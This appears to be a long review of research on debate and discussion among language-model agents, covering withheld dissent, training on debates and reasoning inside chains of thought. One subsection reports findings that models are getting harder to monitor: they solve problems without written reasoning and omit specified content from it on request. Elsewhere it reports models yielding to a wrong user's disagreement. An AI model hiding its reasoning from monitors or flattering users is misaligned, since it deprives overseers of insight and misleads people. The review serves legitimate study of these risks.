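Suppose that $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$. Then $\gamma = 0.6$, and the critical rate $c^*$ is $0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30 per cent of the time, the growth factor is $1 - 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27$, and the correct minority spreads. If they withhold 70 per cent of the time, it is $1 - 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83$, and the minority dies out. These factors slightly exaggerate the speed of change because agents respond to statements from the previous round. With that delay included, the long-run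 factors are 1.18 and 0.87, but the critical rate stays the same.

Silence alone doesn't stop the group from correcting itself. If agents never internalize what they say ($a = 0$), the critical rate is 1, so even rare dissent can eventually spread. If agents internalize the majority's answer 90 per cent of the time, the critical rate in the example falls to 0.4. If reconsidering is no better than chance ($r = 0.5$), $\gamma$ is zero and open dissent can't correct the majority. This is similar to the conclusion of the martingale argument, that discussion helps only when something favours the truth.

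A group above the critical rate can still succeed if enough members start with the right answer. That rate applies to a tiny correct minority in a large group where each agent sees at least three others. In a team of five, even one correct member is a fifth of the team, and chance affects the outcome more.

### Testing the threshold

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues had teams of five agents act as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. All findings were positive and counted equally, so the stronger candidate was the one with more findings. The shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents privately held one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so the weaker candidate appeared to them to lead four to three. Up to three agents in a team had enough private findings to see which candidate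 was stronger.

After answering alone, the agents had three rounds of discussion. In each round, they published a choice and could disclose one private finding, but could not write arguments. To measure belief, the researchers used a separate prompt that gave each agent the same information and asked for an answer that no other agent would see.

They tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three conditions. In one, they asked the models to be honest and told them that "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In another, they told the models that the team valued agreement and that contradicting the group was costly. In the third, they gave neither instruction.

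Agents withheld dissent more often when the instructions favoured agreement. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain from discussion fell as the estimated withholding rate rose relative to its critical value. The pattern held when the researchers estimated the rates from half the tasks and measured the gain on the other half.

They then repeated the experiment on three other sets of questions:

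- On HiddenBench, gains were large and fell as withholding rose relative to the critical rate.
- On MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses in which one altered finding changes the right answer, gains were small but followed the same pattern.
- On MuSiQue, which requires facts from several documents, the pattern was unclear. The estimated net correction rate was negative, so the model predicted no recovery, yet discussion still helped somewhat. The answers were free text, so wrong ones were less likely to agree with each other.

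Withholding was lowest on HiddenBench, where a single private fact can rule out an option. It was highest on MedEInst, where most private facts are neutral and even the decisive one is weak compared with the shared case description. An agent may therefore need both permission and a strong reason to dissent.

However, the measure of withholding has a serious weakness. It counts every case in which an agent's private answer opposed the majority and its next public answer joined it. An agent persuaded by new evidence changes its private answer too, but the measure still counts this as withholding followed by internalization. In the reasoning models, most of the cases counted as withholding were of this kind, with both the visible evidence and the new private answer favouring the majority. Silent disagreement appeared mainly in GPT-4o mini and under the instruction to value agreement.

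Mansuri and colleagues also controlled the withholding rate directly in four models, after recording their predictions. When the program replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that $c = 0$, only GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. When the program made agents state the majority's answer, so that $c = 1$, the gain almost disappeared. This was nearly guaranteed, because the team is scored on its final public answers, which the program had forced to match the majority. The clearest evidence that withholding itself does harm therefore comes from one older model, GPT-4o mini.

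Two further checks cast doubt on the model's account of how groups recover. Teams that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, typically when the group received private evidence, which the model does not include. The researchers also shuffled the amounts of dissent in the recorded discussions to test whether agents reconsider more when they see more disagreement. The expected relationship appeared in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o mini changed its private answers whether or not it saw any dissent, much as GPT-4o had often changed its answers when simply asked to look again.

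The results also come from short discussions among identical agents, and the model reduces every problem to two options. The paper argues that this is the hardest case, because all the mistakes then support the same wrong answer. The paper also cautions that an agent's private answer may not be what it believes, since the private and public answers respond to differently worded requests. The estimated internalization rate changed when agents were asked for both answers together.

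### Reasoning and selective sharing

When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five reasoning models and set it to the lowest level in a sixth, all six gained more from discussion. Withholding showed no consistent change, but internalization stayed the same or fell, and net correction rose. In the model's terms, agents that didn't reason were more likely to keep a correct minority answer in private, so more of them could speak up later.

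What agents disclosed offers another explanation. Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and keep back those that pointed to the right answer. Suppose all five panel members start with the usual private findings, so each wrongly prefers the weaker candidate. What they disclose in the first round determines what everyone sees next:

| What each agent discloses | Findings each agent then sees for the weaker candidate | For the stronger candidate |
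|---|---|---|
| Its one finding for the weaker candidate | 8 | 3 |
| One of its two findings for the stronger candidate | 4 | 7 |

In the first row, the agents have said nothing false, but an agent that counts carefully will become more confident in the wrong choice. An agent that seems to give in to the majority may therefore be reasoning soundly from one-sided evidence. Stasser and Titus expected people to do much the same.

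Mansuri and colleagues separate two steps in a team's work. The pooling rate is how often the disclosed evidence is enough to identify the right answer, and the utilization rate is how often the team then answers correctly. Their product is approximately the team's accuracy. A team that pools enough evidence 80 per cent of the time and answers correctly in half of those cases would be right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a team with a pooling rate of 30 per cent and a utilization rate of 90 per cent. GPT-4o mini resembled the first team and the reasoning models resembled the second, which is why the weaker model could gain more from discussion.

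These results don't mean that designers should generally switch reasoning off, because the hiring task fixes how many agents start out right. Reasoning therefore can't improve their first answers as it would on an ordinary mathematics problem. Designers could let agents reason but require each to disclose its strongest evidence against its own choice.

### Adding dissent or sharing facts

Li, Naito and Shirado tested whether telling some agents to dissent would improve discussion in groups of four on three of their tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3 per cent to 49.2 per cent with one assigned dissenter, but was 34.2 per cent with two. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best without assigned dissenters, at 88.9 per cent, and fell to 30.6 per cent with one. A dissenter may disrupt a group that is already sharing its facts well. Three tasks are too few to show which models need an assigned dissenter.

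Changes that brought out facts had larger and more consistent effects. The researchers tested three on 18 tasks:

| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent reveals all its facts in its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

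In the third row, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Because this combines disclosure with mild dissent, it is unclear how much each contributes. The baseline here is also unusually low compared with the 55.0 per cent that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored after ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks, so the gains may look larger than they would on the whole benchmark.

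Asking for more openness was less effective. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might hold different information raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7. Extending the discussion from 15 to 20 rounds lowered accuracy to 13.3 per cent. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but 0.6 in groups of seven. However, the groups worked on different tasks, and most group sizes had only a few tasks.

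Sharing more information doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) also finds that language models can fail to disclose evidence and, separately, fail to use it once it is disclosed. It cites a study of human groups in which a language model facilitator got people to share more information but didn't improve their decisions.

Hidden profiles are also an unusually favourable test of discussion, because a vote on the first answers is almost certain to fail. In an ordinary debate, every agent reads the same question and has no private facts to disclose. HiddenBench suggests putting all the facts in one prompt where possible, since a single agent with complete information was usually right.

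## Can one model be trained to gain from disagreement?

In some experiments, small models trained on the results of debates did better when answering alone, and in others they did better when challenged. It is harder to tell whether disagreement caused the improvement, because the models could also learn from an answer key or a group's final answer.

An agent loses what it learned in a debate once its message history is gone, but training has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make a set of example texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods can change how the model answers problems it has never seen.

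Testing the trained model on its own is the closest equivalent to the delayed post-test that the Geneva children took alone. The comparison is loose because a child might progress after a few minutes with one partner, while these models train on hundreds or thousands of examples.

### Training on the answer a debate reached

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, used debates to produce training material without any answer key:

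1. Three agents answer a question. If they disagree, each looks for errors in its own reasoning, criticises the other two and answers again. An agent that changes its answer has to add a step of reasoning that nobody has used yet.
2. The debate ends when the agents agree or reach the last round, in which case a majority vote decides.
3. A single model then practises on the same questions, writing eight responses to each. The program scores the responses and shifts the weights towards those that beat the average of the eight.

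The score for a response is

$$r = 2m + 0.5f + 0.5e^{-L/120}$$

where $m$ is 1 if the response matches the debate's answer and 0 if it doesn't, $f$ measures whether it follows the required format, and $L$ is its length in tokens. A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens scores 2.68 if it matches and 0.68 if it does not. When the debate ends in a wrong answer, the model earns the higher score for repeating the mistake.

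The main test was GSM-Plus, a set of school word problems altered to make them harder.

| Model | Alone, before training (%) | Three agents debating (%) | Alone, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

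Every model did better alone after training, by an average of 8.9 points, and beat the three-agent debate with only one response per question. Results on other tests were less uniform. All six models improved on competition mathematics, but Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.4 points on the original, easier word problems. A second cycle of debate and training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects, which memorised answers to mathematics problems can't explain. After training only on the easier word problems, five of the six models gained between 1.1 and 3.4 points on CommonsenseQA, while the smallest lost 2.2.

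The role of the debate is less certain. The score depends only on the answer that the agents reached, not on their arguments, so a majority vote on independent answers could also serve as the target. Srivastava and colleagues compare their trained models with untrained ones and with debates, but the main results include no model trained on such votes. Training on every question also worked better than training only on those where the agents initially disagreed (55.9 per cent against 51.6 per cent for the smallest model). The larger number of questions may fully explain the difference, but those without disagreement were evidently worth including.

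### Training on the discussion itself

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulate the Critical Thinking of LLMs via Debiasing Discussion*, trained models on the exchanges as well as the answers. They argue that models handle opposition badly because they have seen so little of it, and estimate that over 90 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning data contains a single stance. To correct this, they trained on about 256,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which two agents argue for their answers and then rebut each other or concede, before one of them sums up. They deliberately included discussions in which an agent goes from right to wrong, goes from wrong to right, or stays wrong throughout. The agent that sums up has the correct answer and explains the earlier mistakes.

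Four models with six to eight billion parameters learned to reproduce these discussions. Reinforcement learning then treated a discussion as acceptable only if it ended in the correct answer.

In one test, a simulated user always disagreed with the model's first answer. Before training, the models ended up agreeing with the user in 54.5 per cent of cases where the user was wrong and 61.3 per cent where the user was right. After training, they agreed in 10.8 per cent of cases where the user was wrong and 77.4 per cent where the user was right. This is a much better result than Hao and colleagues got by telling GPT-4o to think independently, which reduced both helpful and harmful changes.

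A second test sampled several answers from one model, then either took a vote among them or had the model discuss them with itself. These are averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Vote, before training (%) | Discussion, before training (%) | Vote, after training (%) | Discussion, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.3 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 66.3 |
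| Vicuna 7B | 54.3 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

In all four models, discussion scored lower than the vote before training and higher afterwards. But the training examples came from the same four sources as the test questions, so the models may also have learned the subject matter. Vicuna almost certainly learned some of it, since its vote improved by 12 points.

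A version of Llama 3 trained only on MMLU became better at discussing without becoming better at answering independently, the opposite of what a Geneva experimenter would hope to find in a child. Its discussions improved by 6 to 9 points on each of the four sets, but its vote did not improve on any of them. Much of the improvement in discussion also only made up for its having scored below the vote before training. On MMLU, discussion scored 62 per cent after training, and the vote had scored 61 before it.

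Xiao and colleagues also classified the remaining errors. Models kept their own wrong answer about as often as they switched to the other side's wrong answer. The most common error was to abandon both answers for a new, wrong one.

### Training a model to weigh competing answers

A third approach trains only the agent that makes the final decision. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases this approach on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer described for intelligence analysts. The agent reads five answers, lists the possible conclusions and marks each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each conclusion. In the fence problem, for example, the post at the starting end is inconsistent with 10 and consistent with 11. The agent provisionally picks the conclusion with the least evidence against it, then tries to refute that choice.

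In the first stage of training, the prompt spells out the whole method, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earns rewards for following it, for using the right format and for getting the answer right. In the second, a simplified prompt gradually takes over. The probability of showing the full version is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos \pi t)$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the stage completed. This falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 halfway through and 0.15 at the three-quarter mark. The reward for following the method also loosens, from an exact match to a general similarity.

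On MMLU-Pro, the trained model averaged 65.2 per cent when it decided among answers from five different kinds of agent. The agents averaged 47.9 on their own, and voting among their answers averaged about 48. A reasoning model of the same size scored 58.0 when told to use the same method. Both stages seem necessary, since the first alone gave 49.4 and the second alone 52.1.

Perhaps little of this comes from weighing the other agents' answers. The weakest agents, copies of Mistral 7B, were right 32.5 per cent of the time, yet the trained model still reached 61.8 per cent after reading their answers. With GPT-4 agents, which were right 69.0 per cent of the time, it reached 71.0 per cent. The agents' accuracy differed by 36.5 percentage points, but the trained model's differed by only 9.2. One would expect this if the trained model, which had been trained on such questions with an answer key,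 mostly solved them itself.

The advice had some effect, because adding GPT-4 agents raised accuracy and adding Mistral agents lowered it. But Zhao, Zhao and colleagues did not test the trained model without advice, so their results cannot show whether it does better with advice or without it. When given GPT-4's answers, an untrained decision-maker using an ordinary prompt did just as well as the trained one, at 71.2 per cent.

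In all these experiments, only one model's weights change at a time. Training partners together would let experimenters reward a critic when its objection leads another agent to the right answer. Srivastava and colleagues mention one such system from 2024, ACC-Collab, which trains an answering agent together with a critic and improved scores on reasoning tasks. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues still describe this kind of reinforcement learning as largely unexplored for groups of agents. Two models trained together could also adapt to each other's habits, so an experimenter would need to test each one alone and with an unfamiliar partner.

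### Arguments inside one chain of thought

Vygotsky thought that children turn conversation with others into private thought. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar happens in reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In their view, these models improve by simulating an exchange between different perspectives, although nobody trained them to debate. They cite Minsky, Mikhail Bakhtin and George Herbert Mead for this idea, not Vygotsky.

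They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each chain of thought and counted four "conversational behaviours":

- Question answering, where the text poses a question and then resolves it
- Perspective shift, a move to a different idea, assumption or approach
- Conflict of perspectives, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
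- Reconciliation, where the text combines views that had conflicted

The comparison adjusted for the problem and the length of the text, so that reasoning models would not score higher just by writing more. DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to show repeated question answering than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to show shifts of perspective. QwQ-32B differed even more from its own counterpart, with a difference of 29.3 points on conflict. However, the paper does not list conflict, the behaviour that matters most to the Geneva theory, among the significant increases for DeepSeek-R1.

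On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its solution with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene" and reconsidered. DeepSeek-V3 continued without reconsidering and wrongly concluded that "8 is a reasonable estimate".

The counts describe the text fairly reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's agreement with a human rater was 0.86 for conflict and 0.63 for question answering. The claim that each text contains several characters is much less reliable. Gemini estimated how many speakers each chain of thought contained, divided the text among them, and filled in a personality questionnaire for each. It identified five speakers in DeepSeek-R1's solution to a chemistry problem, including a sceptical verifier.

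To validate this method, Kim, Lai and colleagues removed the names from transcripts of human debates. Gemini assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 per cent when there were four, so it can evidently tell speakers apart when a text has more than one. But one person can write "wait, that's wrong" to correct their own mistake, and a judge asked to list the perspectives in a text will tend to list several even if there is only one. Inhelder's idea of a clash between two expectations held by the same child describes these passages at least as well as the idea of a society does.

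The comparison also cannot show that conflict makes the models more accurate. Training a reasoning model changes many things at once, and the models showed more of these behaviours on harder problems. Kim, Lai and colleagues used a statistical model to attribute over 20 per cent of the accuracy advantage to social behaviours, but they had to assume which measured quantities influence which.

### Altering an internal feature

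An intervention gives stronger evidence. Kim, Lai and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They picked a feature that becomes active on words such as "Oh!", where a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. While the model worked, they added the feature to its internal activity at every token:

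$$h' = h + s\,d$$

Here $h$ is the original activity in one layer, $d$ is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and $s$ is the strength of the change.

The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target using given numbers. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by writing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such puzzles, accuracy was 27.1 per cent with the feature unchanged and 54.8 per cent with $s = 10$. Suppressing the feature with $s = -10$ lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell at a strength of 15 in either direction, and the researchers left those settings out.

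All four conversational behaviours became more frequent at $s = 10$. Checking did too, with Gemini counting about 5.8 more comparisons with the target per solution. Checking is unusually useful in Countdown because doing the sum shows whether an attempt has failed. In one puzzle with the feature suppressed, the model had to reach 75 and gave (46 + 54) / 2 + 77 − 27, which is 100. Redoing the arithmetic would have exposed the mistake without another point of view.

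Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar strategies account for about a fifth of the improvement. They treat the rest as a direct effect of the feature and do not attribute it to conflict. They also tested randomly chosen features, and those associated with conversation raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others. Conversational language therefore seems to help in general, though by far less than the 27.7 points gained from the surprise feature. The experiment shows that the surprise feature affects accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of disagreement, because no condition increased conflict while holding the amount of checking constant.

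### Dialogues and monologues as training examples

The same researchers also tracked how conversational behaviour developed as they trained a small base model, Qwen2.5 3B, on Countdown by reinforcement learning. Correct answers earned 90 per cent of the reward and formatting earned 10 per cent. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent over 250 steps. Question answering and conflict became more common, although neither was rewarded, while reconciliation hardly increased.

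In another set of runs, the model first learned from 500 worked solutions, all with correct answers. One version was trained on conversations between two, three or four characters, such as an "extrovert mathematician" and an "analytical engineer", and the other on solutions to the same problems in a single voice. Reinforcement learning followed, and each version solved the puzzles alone.

| Model and stage of training | After conversations (%) | After monologues (%) |
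|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

The paper's main text reports higher final accuracy for the models trained on conversations, but this is inconsistent with the caption to the graphs, which says that both groups eventually converge. The claim that conversations made learning faster is better supported. Models trained on conversations about Countdown also learned to spot false political headlines faster than models without such training, although that test had no monologue group.

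The conversations may have helped because they included mistakes and corrections, rather than because they had several voices. In the sample conversation, one character gets to 20, another notices that the target is 32, and they recalculate. The sample monologue goes directly to the correct solution and confirms it. If the full sets differ in the same way, only the conversations taught the model how to recover from a failed attempt. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports evidence that models learn mainly from the structure of worked reasoning, including how earlier steps are revised, and less from the content of each step. A fairer control would be a monologue with the same mistakes and corrections. If the model still learned faster from conversations, the case for a social explanation would be much stronger.

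If reasoning models do examine alternatives in private, a partner has less to add. This may partly explain why teams in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off.

### Reasoning that the text does not show

Counting conflicts in a chain of thought is informative only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. The feature experiment is some evidence that it does, because one internal change altered both the text and the accuracy. But that change could have altered each separately, without the written objections affecting the accuracy.

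Recent models make this a bigger problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks how easily another system can monitor a model, partly by reading its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

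According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

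The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining reason better without a written chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

A model told not to write out its reasoning may do so anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. An experimenter therefore has to inspect or restrict the output before concluding that a model solved a problem without writing out its reasoning.

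In DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both now old models, the written objections may well have been part of the computation on hard problems. This may not be true of a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything. Such a model might compare several approaches without writing them down, or write "wait" even after the answer is settled. Editing the text would be more informative than counting the conflicts in it. An experimenter could delete each objection as it appears, let the model continue, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting other sentences of the same length.

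## Do debates between models work for the reasons the theories give?

Debates between models sometimes raise accuracy where the theories predict it, but no experiment has shown that they do so for the reasons the theories give. Copying a stronger model, following the majority or rechecking an answer would produce most of the same results. The most direct test so far is a 2026 master's thesis on the argumentative theory of reasoning. Like the Geneva group's work, this theory is concerned with disagreement, but it treats one-sided arguing much more favourably.

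### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People use it to find reasons that will persuade others and to judge the reasons others give them. Everyone depends on what other people say, and some of it is wrong or dishonest. A listener who checks the reasons is harder to mislead, and a speaker with good reasons can convince even a wary listener.

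According to the theory, people are lazy when they produce arguments and vigilant when they judge other people's. Speakers offer the first reason that seems good enough, usually one that supports what they already think, and look for a better one only if somebody objects. Psychologists call this preference for supporting evidence confirmation bias and usually treat it as a flaw. Mercier and Sperber argue that it helps a group divide the work, because each side argues for its own view and leaves the other side to find the weaknesses. People reasoning alone hear no objections, so nothing corrects the bias.

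A 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues supports the claim about laziness. People solved reasoning problems and justified their answers, then later saw one of their own arguments presented as somebody else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument.

The Geneva group would expect problems when partners only defend their own answers, because this is competitive regulation. According to the argumentative theory, one-sided advocacy is useful if the listeners judge it well. The theory also doesn't require anyone to rebuild their understanding, because a group can succeed by recognising the best argument a member offers.

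### The Wason selection task

The theory's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it.

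In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of college students solved the puzzle alone, compared with 75 per cent of groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences, with 9 per cent of individuals and 50 per cent of groups solving it in one, and 20 and 63 per cent in another. *Reasoning as a social competence* uses the puzzle to illustrate the claim that a group can do better than any of its members.

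A short calculation supports that claim. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent. For a group of six it is about 43 per cent. Even if every solver convinced the rest, fewer than half of such groups would succeed, so some of Moshman and Geil's groups probably worked out an answer that no member would have found alone. For example, one member might have noticed only that the E matters and another only that the 7 does.

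Groups that discuss the puzzle by text chat do less well. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 such groups. Only 11 ended with every member giving the right answer, and 13 agreed on a wrong one. These figures make the groups look less successful than they were, because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message but still counted as members.

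The theory also doesn't easily explain why a correct member often fails to persuade the group. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi had 24 groups of Argentine students decide whether eight arguments were logically valid. Groups scored 78 per cent and individuals 71. But when only one member had been right beforehand, the group reached the right answer 27 per cent of the time. When the arguments were about abortion, the groups' decisions fit majority rule better than the rule that one correct member is enough. Good arguments seem to win mainly when listeners can check them and have no strong opinion about the conclusion.

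People can also learn the puzzle without exchanging arguments. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion with competitive auctions and found that participants learned about as much. The researchers credit the payoffs, which told people how well they were doing, and the pooling of information. The origin of reasoning also does not settle how well people reason alone. Other critics accept that reasoning may have evolved for argument but point out that people now also use it for private reflection and planning.

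### A direct test on language models

In the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines* (University of Bath), Pecher (2026) tested whether the argumentative theory also describes debates between language models. Mistral Large (675 billion parameters), Nemotron Nano 3 and Qwen3 Coder (30 billion each), and Ministral 3 (3 billion) answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

1. Each model answers alone.
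2. Each model criticises the answers of the other three. Its instructions are to point out errors in facts or reasoning.
3. Each model reads the three critiques of its answer and revises.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for four rounds.

Each round takes 12 critiques and 4 revisions, so each question needs 68 model calls, including those for the first answers. Pecher ran the experiment three times, then removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered.

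| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | Nothing | The group improved, and the models' scores moved closer together |
| Sham debate | Critics wrote irrelevant remarks | The larger models hardly changed, and the smaller ones got worse |
| Solo revision | Each model revised its answers without the others | Scores stayed almost constant |
| No revision | Instructions told models to keep their answers | Scores stayed almost constant, but Nemotron improved anyway |

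Solo revision is a valuable control because simply reconsidering the question explained many of GPT-4o's changed answers in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. Here it explains little of the improvement, but it explains much of the improvement in a parallel experiment that ran five copies of GPT-4o mini at different temperatures. At the highest temperature, answers became random words. A copy at a slightly lower temperature improved during debate, but also when it revised alone, probably because it was repairing its own garbled text.

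The sham debate can't show whether models improved because of each other's reasons or each other's answers. A real critique usually reveals which answer the critic prefers, so replacing it with an irrelevant remark removes both, and the thesis has no version with answers alone. Weaker models could have improved by adopting the answers of stronger ones. Copying the strongest model can't explain why Qwen3 Coder eventually overtook Mistral Large, but following the majority could. Pecher also didn't compare the debate with a vote, though 68 calls would be enough for a large one.

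### Laziness, valid criticism and diversity

To look for laziness and vigilance, Pecher took ten of the questions at random and compared the models' answers in debate with their answers in solo revision. Over four rounds, Qwen3 Coder gave 10 more correct answers in debate, Nemotron 7 more and Ministral 4 more, while Mistral Large gave 7 fewer. Pecher reports that the group gave 18 more correct answers overall, but the figures in the thesis add up to 16, including two first answers written before any debate.

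This is evidence that criticism helped three of the models on a handful of questions. It doesn't establish the theory's claim that models judge other models' arguments more strictly than their own. The critics had instructions to find faults, so any vigilance may have come from the prompt. A closer test would use Trouche's method and show a model its own argument under another model's name.

Pecher then checked whether valid criticism led to correct answers, counting a critique as valid if it supported the right option. A correct answer followed 90 per cent of the valid critiques and 53 per cent of the invalid ones.

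But the calculation includes answers that never changed. Suppose that all four models know where Barack Obama was born, one of the ten questions, and that all four are wrong about another. All the critiques would be valid and all the answers correct on the first question, and none would be on the second. The table would show a perfect link between valid criticism and correct answers, even though no model had influenced another. Only cases in which a model started with a wrong answer and then read a valid critique could show that it learned from criticism.

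The test of diversity used groups of four identical models, in small, medium and large versions. None of the groups improved, and those with small or medium models got slightly worse. Pecher considers this the strongest evidence for the argumentative theory and concludes that debate requires diversity.

Other explanations predict the same result. In the model by Choi and colleagues, agents that only count answers gain nothing on average, so identical agents that never evaluated arguments would also fail to improve on average. A group of copies also has no stronger member to imitate. And the result doesn't hold generally. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), Tak, Misu and colleagues had groups of three models discuss variants of the Wason puzzle and scored each answer by the share of cards it treated correctly. Groups of three identical Qwen3-14B models improved from 0.73 to 0.85,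 as large a gain as any mixed group made.

Pecher's last experiment tested five models separately against a fixed panel of eight critics.

| Model | First answers (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 12B | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | 10.3 | 23.3 |

Pecher concludes that the smallest Gemma model is better at seeking the truth than ordinary benchmarks suggest, but the model may only be easier to persuade. The panel included Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, both far larger than any of the models tested, and a model that readily changes its answer when criticized will do well if its critics are mostly right.

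The thesis includes no significance tests, and Pecher describes the findings as suggestive. They fit the argumentative theory and imitation about equally well.

### Differences between models and human partners

The argumentative theory relies on groups whose members have different biases. Copies of a model share the same biases, and disagreement between them may be accidental. Shao demonstrated this by giving each agent the answer that a real person had brought to a Wason discussion, so the agents started with human disagreements. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 per cent of the agent groups. When the agents reasoned before answering, 95.6 per cent of their groups ended in full agreement.

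In ordinary chat mode, much of the agreement between agents came from seeing their peers' messages. Hiding the messages reduced agreement from 87 to 31 per cent. In reasoning mode, hiding them reduced agreement only from 100 to 91 per cent. These agents reached the same answer separately, so discussion added little to their agreement.

The shared answer was not always right. Shao also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, to stop the model from recognising the puzzle. Almost all the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12 per cent with the familiar cards.

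Debate makes agents' errors even more alike. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) estimates how many independent voters a group of three agents is equivalent to. The number is three if the agents' errors are unrelated, and one if all three are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, it was between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone for twelve rounds.

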